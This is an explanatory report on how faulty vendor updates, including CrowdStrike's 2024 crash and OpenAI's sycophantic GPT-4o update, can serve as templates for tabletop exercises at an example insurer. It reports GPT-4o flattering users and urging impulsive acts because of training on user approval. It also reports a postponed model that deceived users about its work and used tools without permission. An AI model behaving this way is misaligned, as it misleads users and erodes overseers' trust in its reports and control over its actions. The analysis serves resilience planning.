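# Faulty Vendor Updates as Templates for AI Failure Scenarios

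## What faulty vendor updates are and why exercises borrow from them

A vendor update is a change that a supplier makes to software, configuration or a model and that customers receive, often automatically. Security products fetch new detection rules several times a day, operating systems install patches overnight, and companies that host AI models replace or adjust them on their own servers. Most updates go unnoticed, but a faulty one breaks customers' systems or makes them work less well. Because the supplier sends the same change to every customer, thousands of organisations can have the same fault within hours of each other. An organisation that relies on AI can base exercises on these events, whether they involved ordinary software or AI models, to practise responding to failures of its own.

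### Two routes to the customer

Some updates arrive as files on endpoints, which are the customer's own computers, such as laptops, tills and servers. Falcon, a product of the US security company CrowdStrike, works this way. It puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of file that the company sends to the sensor. New versions of the sensor go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can keep any part of their fleet one or two versions behind. Small configuration files, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, tell the installed sensor what behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sent these from its cloud at what it calls "operational speed", and it promised customers detailed control over when and where they are deployed only after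 the crash of July 2024. An administrator who kept every sensor two versions behind therefore still received the configuration files. CrowdStrike stresses that these files are neither code nor a kernel driver, which is a good reason to count configuration as an update in its own right.

Other updates never reach the customer's machines. A hosted AI model runs on the provider's servers. The customer sends text and gets an answer back, and the provider can change what produces the answer. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT assistant, in the year after launch. ChatGPT users received these updates without installing anything.

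Businesses that build a model into their own software have more say, because their software specifies a model in every request. It can name a pinned version, which is fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full Claude model ID refers to one snapshot whose weights (the numbers learned in training) never change, while the short aliases for some earlier models point to the most recent snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved its alias chat-latest to a new model four times between late June and late November 2026. Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for production use, but software that named chat-latest got the new model anyway.

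Pinning a model fixes its weights, but the software around them can still change, including the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen requests for safety and the logic that picks each next word. Anthropic warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same model ID, and that they are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly.

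### The two main events

On Friday 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. (Microsoft dates the release to 18 July, the date on the US west coast at the time.) Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. TechTarget reported that it halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July.

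OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though fewer may have talked to the changed model.

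### How a faulty update differs from an outage

In an ordinary service outage, such as when a data centre loses power, the supplier's service stops responding, and the customer's contingency plan assumes the supplier is unavailable. During the CrowdStrike crash, the supplier was running normally and used its own systems to withdraw the faulty file, which no one else could have stopped from going out. A plan that begins "if the vendor is unavailable" would not obviously have applied.

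The supplier also meant to make the change. CrowdStrike released its file "as part of regular operations", and OpenAI reviewed its update and chose to launch it. Defences against intruders are designed to detect things that should not be there, but a faulty update comes through a channel the customer already trusts. The customer also does not always know that anything has changed. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later listed the lack of an announcement among its errors. A business that noticed odd answers that weekend had little to suggest that an update was the cause.

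Finally, a faulty system may keep working. A behaviour regression is a change after which an AI system still answers but answers worse in some respect. GPT-4o stayed available throughout the four or five days in question, so an uptime chart would have shown no problem. In the CrowdStrike crash, by contrast, the affected machines stopped working. This difference affects much of the planning, because an owner has to decide what to do about a stopped machine but can go on using a fluent, slightly wrong one without making any decision.

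### Tabletop exercises and "severe but plausible"

Organisations prepare for such incidents by discussing them in advance. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard US government guidance. It defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion, held in a classroom or in small groups, in which people with roles in a plan describe what they would do in an emergency. A facilitator presents a scenario, a chronological narrative of a hypothetical incident, and asks questions about it. Participants don't operate any equipment. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. A test measures the systems themselves, for instance by cutting the power to one.

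An inject is a piece of news given to the players during an exercise. Grance and colleagues describe it as a message scripted in advance, and they have the organisers keep a chronological list of the simulated events. A typical inject for a faulty update might read: "09:20. The service desk has had 300 calls in ten minutes, all about blue screens." Injects suit this subject because in a real event information arrives piecemeal and some early reports are wrong. Their guide deals with exercises for a single organisation, but a faulty update hits thousands at once, so the scenario writer also has to script what happens outside the organisation, such as the vendor's support line being engaged or a business partner having the same problem.

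UK financial regulators use the phrase "severe but plausible" to describe how bad a test scenario should be. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It requires each firm to identify its important business services, which are the services to outsiders whose disruption could endanger the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it can accept, always with a time limit. It must then test regularly whether it could stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, uses the same phrase in *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing*, part of its rules.

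The regulators set no numerical threshold for a "severe but plausible" scenario. The PRA suggests that firms make a scenario harder by removing more resources, or by removing one for longer. It does not expect them to cope with circumstances "beyond severe or implausible", and gives the loss of power, transport or telecommunications as a case where some firms would fail. It still wants firms to test some scenarios that they expect to fail, because managers benefit from knowing the firm's limits, and it advises against spending much time on how probable an incident is. The FCA asks for adverse circumstances that vary in nature, severity and duration, and its examples include corrupted data and the loss of a third party's service.

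In March 2024 the Investment Association, a British trade body, published a guide meant partly to clarify the ambiguous phrase "severe but plausible", as Regulation Tomorrow reported. The CrowdStrike crash happened four months later, and the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* now cites it as an example of a severe but plausible scenario.

A less famous passage in the PRA's rules may matter more to anyone who relies on AI. The PRA states that a service which continues "but has insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and recognises that continuing can do more harm than stopping. On this reading, a firm cannot pass its test just by showing that the model kept answering.

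### Why start from a real event

The PRA suggests that firms draw scenarios from previous incidents and near misses, in their own sector or in others. The most obvious advantage is that nobody can dismiss the premise. Before July 2024, participants at most firms would have objected to a scenario in which a security supplier crashed 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, and they would have spent the exercise debating the scenario instead of examining the plan.

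Real events also come with details that fit together and that a writer would be unlikely to make up. Their timelines, for example, tend to be less tidy than those of invented scenarios. CrowdStrike distributed its faulty file for little over an hour, but ten days later it was still counting the sensors that had come back online. OpenAI finished its rollout on a Friday and monitored early use over the weekend, so evidence built up while many business customers were presumably not at work.

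The disadvantage is that an event has to become famous before anyone borrows from it, and faults become famous by being large and obvious. Microsoft called incidents like the CrowdStrike crash infrequent. That matters little for severity, given the PRA's advice about probability, but it affects which kind of fault a team learns to recognise. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI recorded a fix for an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in two models released to developers three days before. In an entry of a few lines, it recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations and retry the affected work, but it did not give the number of customers affected or the size of the drop in quality. Less obvious faults like this are probably much more common than large ones, though the public record is a poor place to count them. A team that rehearses only the 2024 crash will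 practise for the kind of failure it was least likely to miss.

A faithful copy is also weaker because players know how the incident ended, and CrowdStrike maintains that the exact scenario can no longer recur. An exercise works better if it keeps the structure of the event (the short exposure, the long repair, the trusted channel) and changes the vendor, the product and the day of the week.

### An example insurer, and six questions

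The example from here on is an invented insurer with 40,000 staff computers, all running a security agent from the same vendor. A hosted AI model also writes 20,000 claim summaries a day for the insurer, which claims handlers read before they decide what to pay. A faulty update to either the agent or the model could therefore affect the insurer. If the insurer were British, the summaries would not count as an important business service, because no outsider receives them. Paying claims almost certainly would, and the PRA expects a firm to test the entire chain of activities behind such a service, including the summaries.

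A bad file on the endpoints could stop all 40,000 of this insurer's computers before the office opened. The GPT-4o behaviour regression lasted from the Thursday of the rollout to the Tuesday when the rollback ended. A regression that long would leave up to 100,000 doubtful summaries in the insurer's claim files, and handlers would already have acted on some of them.

The same six questions apply to every fault, whether in a security file or in a model.

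1. How did it pass testing? The vendor had checks, and the fault got through them. The main source here is the post-incident report, the account of causes and repairs that a vendor publishes after a failure.

2. How fast did it spread? In a staged rollout the vendor releases to a small group first, then to larger ones, with a pause to look for trouble between steps. The length of that pause is the bake time. Without stages, every customer is in the first group.

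3. How loud was it? Loudness is how plainly a fault shows itself to those affected, from a crashed screen to a slightly higher error rate. It largely governs the time to detection, which runs from first exposure until someone able to act recognises the fault.

4. What access did it have? Software in kernel mode, the most privileged level of an operating system, can stop the whole machine when it fails. The blast radius is how many systems and services one fault can disable. For the insurer's model, the answer depends on whether it only drafts text for a handler or can also change a claim record.

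5. How did the vendor or the customer reverse it? Usually by rollback, a return to the previous version. The time to reversal runs from detection until the faulty version has stopped running or being sent out.

6. What did it leave behind? The time to recovery runs from first exposure until the affected service works normally again, and it can be far longer than the reversal. Crashed computers need repair. Work done with a faulty model needs a look-back review, in which staff re-check it after the provider has withdrawn the version, and the insurer can only do that if it recorded which version wrote which summary.

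## How a faulty update gets past the vendor's tests

CrowdStrike and OpenAI both tested the updates that failed in July 2024 and April 2025, respectively. CrowdStrike ran automated tests and a stress test on the feature that later crashed its customers' computers, and it checked the faulty file before release. OpenAI put its new version of GPT-4o through four kinds of review, including a trial with real users. Both companies later explained why their checks did not catch the faults. Exercise writers need these explanations because players will ask how a competent vendor could have missed the problem.

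### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

The defect that caused the CrowdStrike crash existed for five months before it did any harm. In February 2024 the company released version 7.11 of its sensor, which could look for attacks that misuse interprocess communication, the channels Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the four parts of this feature worked.

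- A template type is a kind of blank form, built into the sensor's code. It fixes which facts about an event the sensor can examine, one to a field.
- A template instance is a copy of the form that CrowdStrike's engineers have filled in. Each field holds either a specific pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything.
- A channel file carries a bundle of these filled-in forms to the sensor. The file for the new template had the number 291.
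- The Content Interpreter is the program inside the sensor that compares events on the computer with the patterns in the file.

CrowdStrike's definition of the new template listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. CrowdStrike's build tools would have caught the mistake if they had compared the two numbers.

CrowdStrike then ran a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, chosen to represent normal operation, on every supported version of Windows. Staff picked the data for these cases by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time. Because a wildcard matches anything, the interpreter never had to look up the 21st value, so the tests did not reveal that it was missing.

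CrowdStrike also had a program called the Content Validator, which checked each new channel file against the template's definition before release. The definition listed 21 fields, so a pattern in the 21st passed the check.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more template instances for this template, and one of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field. To apply it, the interpreter had to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20. A bounds check, a short piece of code that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash, but this part of the interpreter had none. The interpreter read whatever lay in memory beyond the list, hit an invalid address and failed. The sensor's driver runs in kernel mode, so Windows stopped the whole machine. Programmers can often write code that catches an error and carries on, but Windows does not allow this for a read of invalid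 system memory. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of any interprocess communication, presumably very soon on a working computer.

CrowdStrike blames the combination of the mismatched count, the missing bounds check and the lack of a test with a specific pattern in the 21st field. That seems fair, because correcting any one of them would have prevented the crash. The new pattern would have worked with 21 values supplied. A bounds check would have blocked the read, and the worst result might have been a missed detection. A test with a specific pattern in the 21st field would probably have revealed the mistake by the end of February.

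### Why several earlier files had worked

CrowdStrike had already released several template instances of this type before July without problems. All of them had wildcards in the 21st field, as the tests did, so none had required the value that was missing on every machine running version 7.11.

The stress test had the same gap. CrowdStrike wanted to know whether the new template would slow computers down or produce too many detections, so it created the heaviest load by using an instance that matched every possible value in every field. This was a sensible way to measure load, but it meant the test could not trigger the fault.

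CrowdStrike also puts each Windows release of the sensor through Microsoft's driver certification programme, after internal tests that include fault injection and fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large amounts of random or malformed data. During certification the sensor uses the channel files current at the time, so a file written months later could make the certified code do something it had never done under test. The July file changed which parts of that code ran and therefore needed its own tests.

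Before the crash, CrowdStrike tested a new template together with its first instance and checked later instances with the validator. The earlier releases all repeated the same trial, because each had a wildcard in the last field. Their success would have made this process look safe, but even a hundred such releases would have been evidence only that wildcards worked, not of what would happen when a file used that field.

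A careful customer would also have missed the fault. Suppose the example insurer had installed version 7.11 on 500 of its 40,000 computers in the spring and watched them for two months. The 500 would have run without trouble, because the pilot would have tested the sensor with the spring's files and the fault appeared only with a file from July. The insurer would then have approved the version for all its computers.

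### How several good changes made GPT-4o worse

OpenAI has not reported a coding error in the GPT-4o update. The training did roughly what OpenAI had set it up to do, and the company's process for making updates helps explain how that produced a model that flattered users.

OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a very large body of text. It first trains the model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals. Each signal scores one quality, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, how well the answer follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), or how much users like it. The weights OpenAI gives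 these signals determine what kind of model the training produces.

OpenAI had several candidate changes for its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

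An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen, as OpenAI's account does not give the real weights. A user writes that he will resign tomorrow to live off a business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins. If OpenAI moves a fifth of the total weight to approval, the frank answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 and still beats the flattering one, which scores 0.58. A different change moves a fifth of the weight to another signal that gives the two answers the same scores as approval does, and the result is the same when OpenAI tests that change alone. With both changes in place, the main signal has only three-fifths of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60.

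The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once the agreeable signals have more than a third of the weight. Tests of single changes would still show the frank answer ahead below that share, but above it training pushes the model towards flattery on every prompt of this kind. The real case was messier than this example because memory and fresher data are not reward signals in any simple sense. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

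### The four checks and the testers' doubts

OpenAI combines the changes into a single model and reviews it before release. The April version went through four kinds of checks.

Offline evaluations are sets of test prompts that OpenAI runs without users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats them as a stand-in for how useful the model will be. The April results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

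OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. OpenAI does not report the April results separately, but the update presumably passed, because it was released. The evaluations focused on the direct harm a malicious user could do with the model, and also covered its answers in serious situations, such as questions about suicide or health. Tests built around malicious users are poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because the person at risk is an ordinary user whom the model agrees with too readily. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but at that time it used them mostly to track progress and did not let them directly block a release.

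In A/B tests, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The users in the April test seemed to like the new version.

In the remaining and least formal check, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend time talking to each new model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

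OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few experts' subjective concerns were enough reason to withhold the update when two sets of numbers were encouraging. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had some reason to release the update despite its testers' unease. Designers who have worked with one version of a model for months often find the next one odd, and a complaint about tone sounds like a matter of taste. A company that stopped every time somebody felt uneasy would release very little. But this defence is weaker because OpenAI already knew about the risk. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Their work was not yet part of the release process,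 so the testers had no way to measure what felt wrong.

The encouraging A/B result was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. A version that had learned to please users at the expense of candour would score well on such a test because of that fault. Later research suggests that the problem is general. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models responding to people's personal dilemmas sided with the person 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they had been right. If those results hold for ordinary chatbot use, users asked which version they prefer will often choose the more sycophantic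 one.

### What the two failures have in common

In both cases, the tests missed the condition that failed. CrowdStrike's 12 test cases, stress test and early releases all used a wildcard in the last field of its new template, so the template never ran with a specific pattern there. OpenAI's evaluations covered many qualities of its new model but not how readily it agreed with people who were wrong, which was the quality that had worsened. Both companies had plenty of tests, so the number of tests was a poor guide to the size of the gap.

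OpenAI tested its update more realistically than CrowdStrike did. CrowdStrike's validator checked the July file against a written definition, but the company didn't run the file on a sensor before release. Running it on even one test machine would have exposed the fault by crashing it. OpenAI tested the finished product with real users but learned nothing about its sycophancy, because it took their approval as a sign of quality.

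Both vendors also used checks that depended on what they were checking. The Content Validator expected 21 inputs because it used the same definition that CrowdStrike's engineers used to write the file, so it was bound to agree with the file regardless of how many inputs the sensor supplied. OpenAI's user ratings similarly overlapped with the reward used to train the model. The GPT-4o testers' impressions came from a separate source, and they pointed to the fault.

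The insurer could easily repeat these mistakes when it tests a new version of the model that writes its claim summaries. Suppose it runs the new version on 200 old claims and asks handlers to rate the results. If every claim is straightforward and involves only one policy, the test cannot show that the model confuses two policies held by the same customer. Handlers in a hurry may also prefer summaries that are short, fluent and consistent with their first impression of the claim, so a version that leaves out awkward facts could get better ratings than the old one. A check that does not depend on handlers' preferences, such as comparing the dates and amounts in each summary with the claim file, would be less likely to pass a faulty version.

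A small test can miss a small rise in the error rate even when it includes the right cases. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 1% of summaries and the new one in 1.5%. In a test of 200 claims, the insurer would expect two errors from the old version and three from the new, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. It would need nearly 8,000 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At 20,000 summaries a day, the new version would produce about 100 more faulty summaries daily than the old one.

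### What each vendor changed

CrowdStrike published its analysis on 6 August 2024, 18 days after the crash. The table gives the changes to its code and its testing.

| The gap | The change | When |
|---|---|---|
| The build tools did not compare fields with values | They now check the number for every template. CrowdStrike found no other template with a mismatch | In use from 27 July |
| The interpreter had no bounds check | CrowdStrike added one, along with a check that the list has the length the file expects | Written on 25 July; due to reach sensors from version 7.11 onwards by 9 August |
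| The sensor supplied 20 values | It supplies 21 | Due in the same release |
| Tests used a wildcard in the last field | Automated tests try a specific pattern in each field | Done for existing templates by 6 August; compulsory for new ones |
| The validator relied on the definition's count | It accepts only a wildcard in the 21st field of this template. A further check compares each file with the values the sensor supplies | The further check was due by 19 August |
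| CrowdStrike tested only the first instance with a new template | It tests every new instance | In place by 6 August |

Some of these changes address only the fault that had already happened, such as the rule about the 21st field, which has no use outside this one template. The tests with a specific pattern in every field are much broader, but they too cover a weakness that CrowdStrike now knows about. The bounds check, by contrast, works even when nobody has thought of the right test. If a future file goes wrong in some new way and sends the interpreter past the end of a list in that part of the code, the check should stop the read before it can crash the computer.

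CrowdStrike also completed fuzz testing for this template and began to extend it to other parts of the sensor that process such files. The company already fuzzed sensor releases, so the earlier fuzzing evidently missed this fault. It hired two outside software security firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality process from development to deployment. It added staged rollouts for these files, which limit the damage from faults that the tests miss.

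On 2 May 2025, OpenAI announced changes that mostly concerned what can stop a launch. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. This rule would have given much more weight to the testers who were uneasy in April 2025. OpenAI also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to consider an extra "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release and report directly to the company.

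These promises are harder to verify than CrowdStrike's. An outsider can in principle inspect a bounds check, but a commitment to take impressions more seriously depends on how managers act when the numbers look good and the launch date is close. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations will not catch every problem and that some will appear only in real use.

OpenAI now publishes more about its chat updates. In 2025 it described its safety testing for big launches in public technical safety reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for a ChatGPT update of 7 October 2026, has sections on hallucinations, health answers, mental health, deceptive interactions with users and the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. With such results public, readers can see a new kind of case, in which the vendor measures a decline and releases the update anyway.

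### When the vendor measures the drop and releases anyway

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it wanted more concise answers and less excessive flattery. The update reached users on the Free and Go plans and logged-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only as a fallback after using up their message allowance with the main model.

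OpenAI tested the new version against the one it had released on 7 October and published the results as an addendum to the system card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists the addendum among its updates. According to Infobae (2026), a news site, the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August 2026 model. The addendum gave the error rates only in a chart.

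It did give figures for health. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of realistic conversations about health. As OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains, doctors write the marking criteria, which cover accuracy, safety, communication, completeness and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. Infobae reported these scores, out of 100:

| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October | Change |
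|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (more difficult questions) | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

The average answer became about 12% shorter, falling from 3,361 characters to 2,970. Shorter answers may explain part of the decline, because HealthBench rewards completeness. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since the main score is already adjusted for length and factual errors also increased. Scores on the difficult questions fell the most in both absolute and proportional terms, by about a sixth.

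The addendum gives the new version's MentalHealthBench score a standard error of about 0.97 points, a measure of how far the score might vary by chance. If the older version's score was equally uncertain, the three-point gap is a little more than twice its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The fall of 0.8 on HealthBench Professional could more easily be noise. All the scores in the table and all six error measures worsened, which makes a real decline more likely. However, the tests probably overlap in what they measure, so they shouldn't count as eleven separate pieces of evidence.

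The release is defensible. OpenAI had to withdraw an update in 2025 because it flattered users excessively, and Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general sued the company on 14 October 2026, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily compliant. A less flattering model might help some users more than two points on a health test would. The new version was also still more accurate than the one people were using in August.

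The case against the update is that outsiders can see how much it lowered health scores but have to take the reduction in flattery on trust. Infobae notes, following the AI news site Mixed, that OpenAI gave no comparative results for that reduction. The lower health scores may also matter more in ChatGPT than in most products. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*, and this update went mainly to people who don't pay.

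Whether the release broke OpenAI's 2025 promises depends on how strictly one reads them. The company had said it would formally consider hallucination as a reason to block a launch, but not that any increase in errors would be enough. A version that beats the August model could well meet a fixed standard and still be worse than its immediate predecessor, so much depends on which earlier version the vendor compares it with. That version's date matters as well as its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes July and August versions of models that share a name, and OpenAI used both at once in different products.

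OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back after poor test results. A month before the Luna update, it postponed a larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra. am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, a Hong Kong report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, says internal tests found that the model was more inclined to deceive users when reporting on its work, and that it carried out tasks or used outside tools without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described both as steps backwards. OpenAI presumably judged that a model that acts without permission could do far more harm than a chatbot whose health answers had become slightly worse. In both cases its tests revealed the problem before release, and the outcome depended on how much decline the company would accept.

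A vendor makes that judgement for its customers as a whole, and a particular customer might judge differently. The October update changed ChatGPT and would not necessarily have affected a model that the insurer calls from its own software, but a similar update to that model could cause trouble. If the average claim summary were 1,500 characters long, a 12% cut would remove about 180 characters, or one or two sentences. Handlers would probably welcome the shorter text, and losing padding would do no harm. But if the cut removed the sentence about when the policy lapsed, the insurer might pay a claim it did not owe.

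The insurer would have one advantage over the customers taken by surprise in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI published its findings on the day of the Luna update, so a customer could have learned of the decline from them rather than from bad answers. The insurer would benefit only if someone there is responsible for reading such documents, looks at the charts as well as the announcement, and can delay the new version or order extra checks on the summaries.

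## Faulty updates from 2010 to 2026

Fourteen years before the CrowdStrike crash, another security company disabled its customers' Windows computers with a file of detection rules. Similar failures have happened every few years since, at cloud companies as well as security vendors, and some of the vendors have published detailed accounts. Comparing these failures helps to separate what was peculiar to CrowdStrike and OpenAI from what scenario writers should expect to happen again.

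### Antivirus products that removed healthy files

Antivirus programs compare the files on a computer with descriptions of known malware, and vendors update these descriptions often. A false positive is a clean file that matches one of them. Most do little harm, but a false positive on a file that Windows needs can disable the computer if the antivirus program removes that file.

McAfee, a US antivirus company, released virus definition file 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time (13:00 UTC) on 21 April 2010, according to a company statement printed by the security news site Krebs on Security (2010). The file wrongly identified svchost.exe, a program that Windows uses to run many of its background services, as a virus. US-CERT (2010), the US government's computer emergency team, traced the reported problems to computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Marcho (2010) explained on a Microsoft blog that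 some computers restarted repeatedly after McAfee's software quarantined the program. Others stayed on but lost their network connection.

Many companies distributed McAfee's files with its management tool, ePolicy Orchestrator. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the tool seems to have spread the bad file faster, and it could not undo the damage because the affected computers were offline. McAfee released a corrected file and a repair tool that restored svchost.exe. In instructions reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), it warned anyone who saw the false alarm not to restart before carrying out the repair. A customer thread about the problem began on McAfee's support forum at 9:54 a.m., which would be 54 minutes after the release if Krebs was using Eastern time, as he did elsewhere in the same post.

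On 19 September 2012, the British security company Sophos released a detection rule that wrongly flagged programs with an updating function as malware. *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012), a blog's copy of the company's notice, gives 21:32 UTC that day as the time of the correction. But the rule had also flagged Sophos's own updater, as The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012) reported, so many computers could no longer fetch the fix. In an unverified reader comment to the SANS Internet Storm Center, an administrator at a medical facility said he had set Sophos to move or delete suspect files, and it removed a component of the electronic health record program, which then crashed whenever staff opened it. On 16 November, 58 days after the fault, Toronto Metropolitan University told staff in *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012) that Sophos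 was still not working on some computers.

The US vendor Webroot told customers that it had sent out a faulty rule for 13 minutes from 11:52 a.m. Mountain Time on 24 April 2017, and that its software had quarantined good applications as a result (Webroot, 2017). TechTarget reported that the rule also caught Windows system files and affected managed service providers, which look after computers for other businesses. A day later, Webroot still had no general repair and asked customers not to uninstall the product or empty the quarantine. It had a repair tool by 28 April, according to a company notice copied into the forum thread *Webroot antivirus goes bananas, starts trashing Windows system files* (2017).

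On Friday 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft's security product Defender made it delete ordinary shortcuts, the small files behind icons on the desktop and Start menu. Defender has an optional rule that stops macros in Office documents from calling Windows functions directly, and the update made this rule match shortcuts. AppRiver (2023), a status page that relays Microsoft's notices, puts the start at 08:51 UTC. Microsoft issued a corrected build the next day, but it did not restore the deleted shortcuts (Directions on Microsoft, 2023). Woodgate (2023) explained for Microsoft in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the fault affected only customers who had turned the rule on in block mode. If the example insurer had set the rule only to record matches on its 40,000 computers, its staff would have noticed nothing that Friday.

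In all four cases the antivirus program worked as designed but acted on a wrong description. Where the times are public, the vendors corrected the description within hours or a day, but their customers had to do most of the remaining work.

### Cloudflare's firewall rule of 2019

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. Its web application firewall inspects each request for signs of an attack. On 2 July 2019 an engineer released a new firewall rule containing a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Some patterns can make a computer try an enormous number of ways to match the same text before giving up. Cloudflare (2019) found that this one used nearly all the processor capacity serving web traffic across its network. The outage lasted 27 minutes, and BYU's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*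 notes that it also disabled services Cloudflare's engineers needed to fix the problem.

Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages, first to a site its own employees used, then to sites for free customers, and then to a last trial before general release. Firewall rules skipped most of these stages, as Willison (2019) noted. Cloudflare had a good reason for releasing the rules quickly. Two months earlier, it had used the same fast channel to protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, and a slow rollout would have left some of them exposed for longer. CrowdStrike gave a similar reason for releasing its own configuration files quickly.

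### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report on this outage in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), below a log of its own checkout and payment problems. Passages that ITPro quotes from Google in *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* match this copy.

Programs use Google's services by sending requests, and a system called Service Control checks whether each sender has permission and is within its quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads the rules from a database in that region, but Google copies rule changes to every region almost immediately.

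On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature that checked an extra kind of quota policy. It released the code region by region, as vendors should, but the new part would run only when a policy of the new kind appeared in the database. None did during the rollout, so that part was never tested in any region. It also could not handle a missing value.

At about 17:45 UTC on 12 June, someone at Google entered a policy change with fields left blank by mistake. The change reached every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control read the blank fields, followed a reference that pointed to nothing, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests to Google's services failed around the world.

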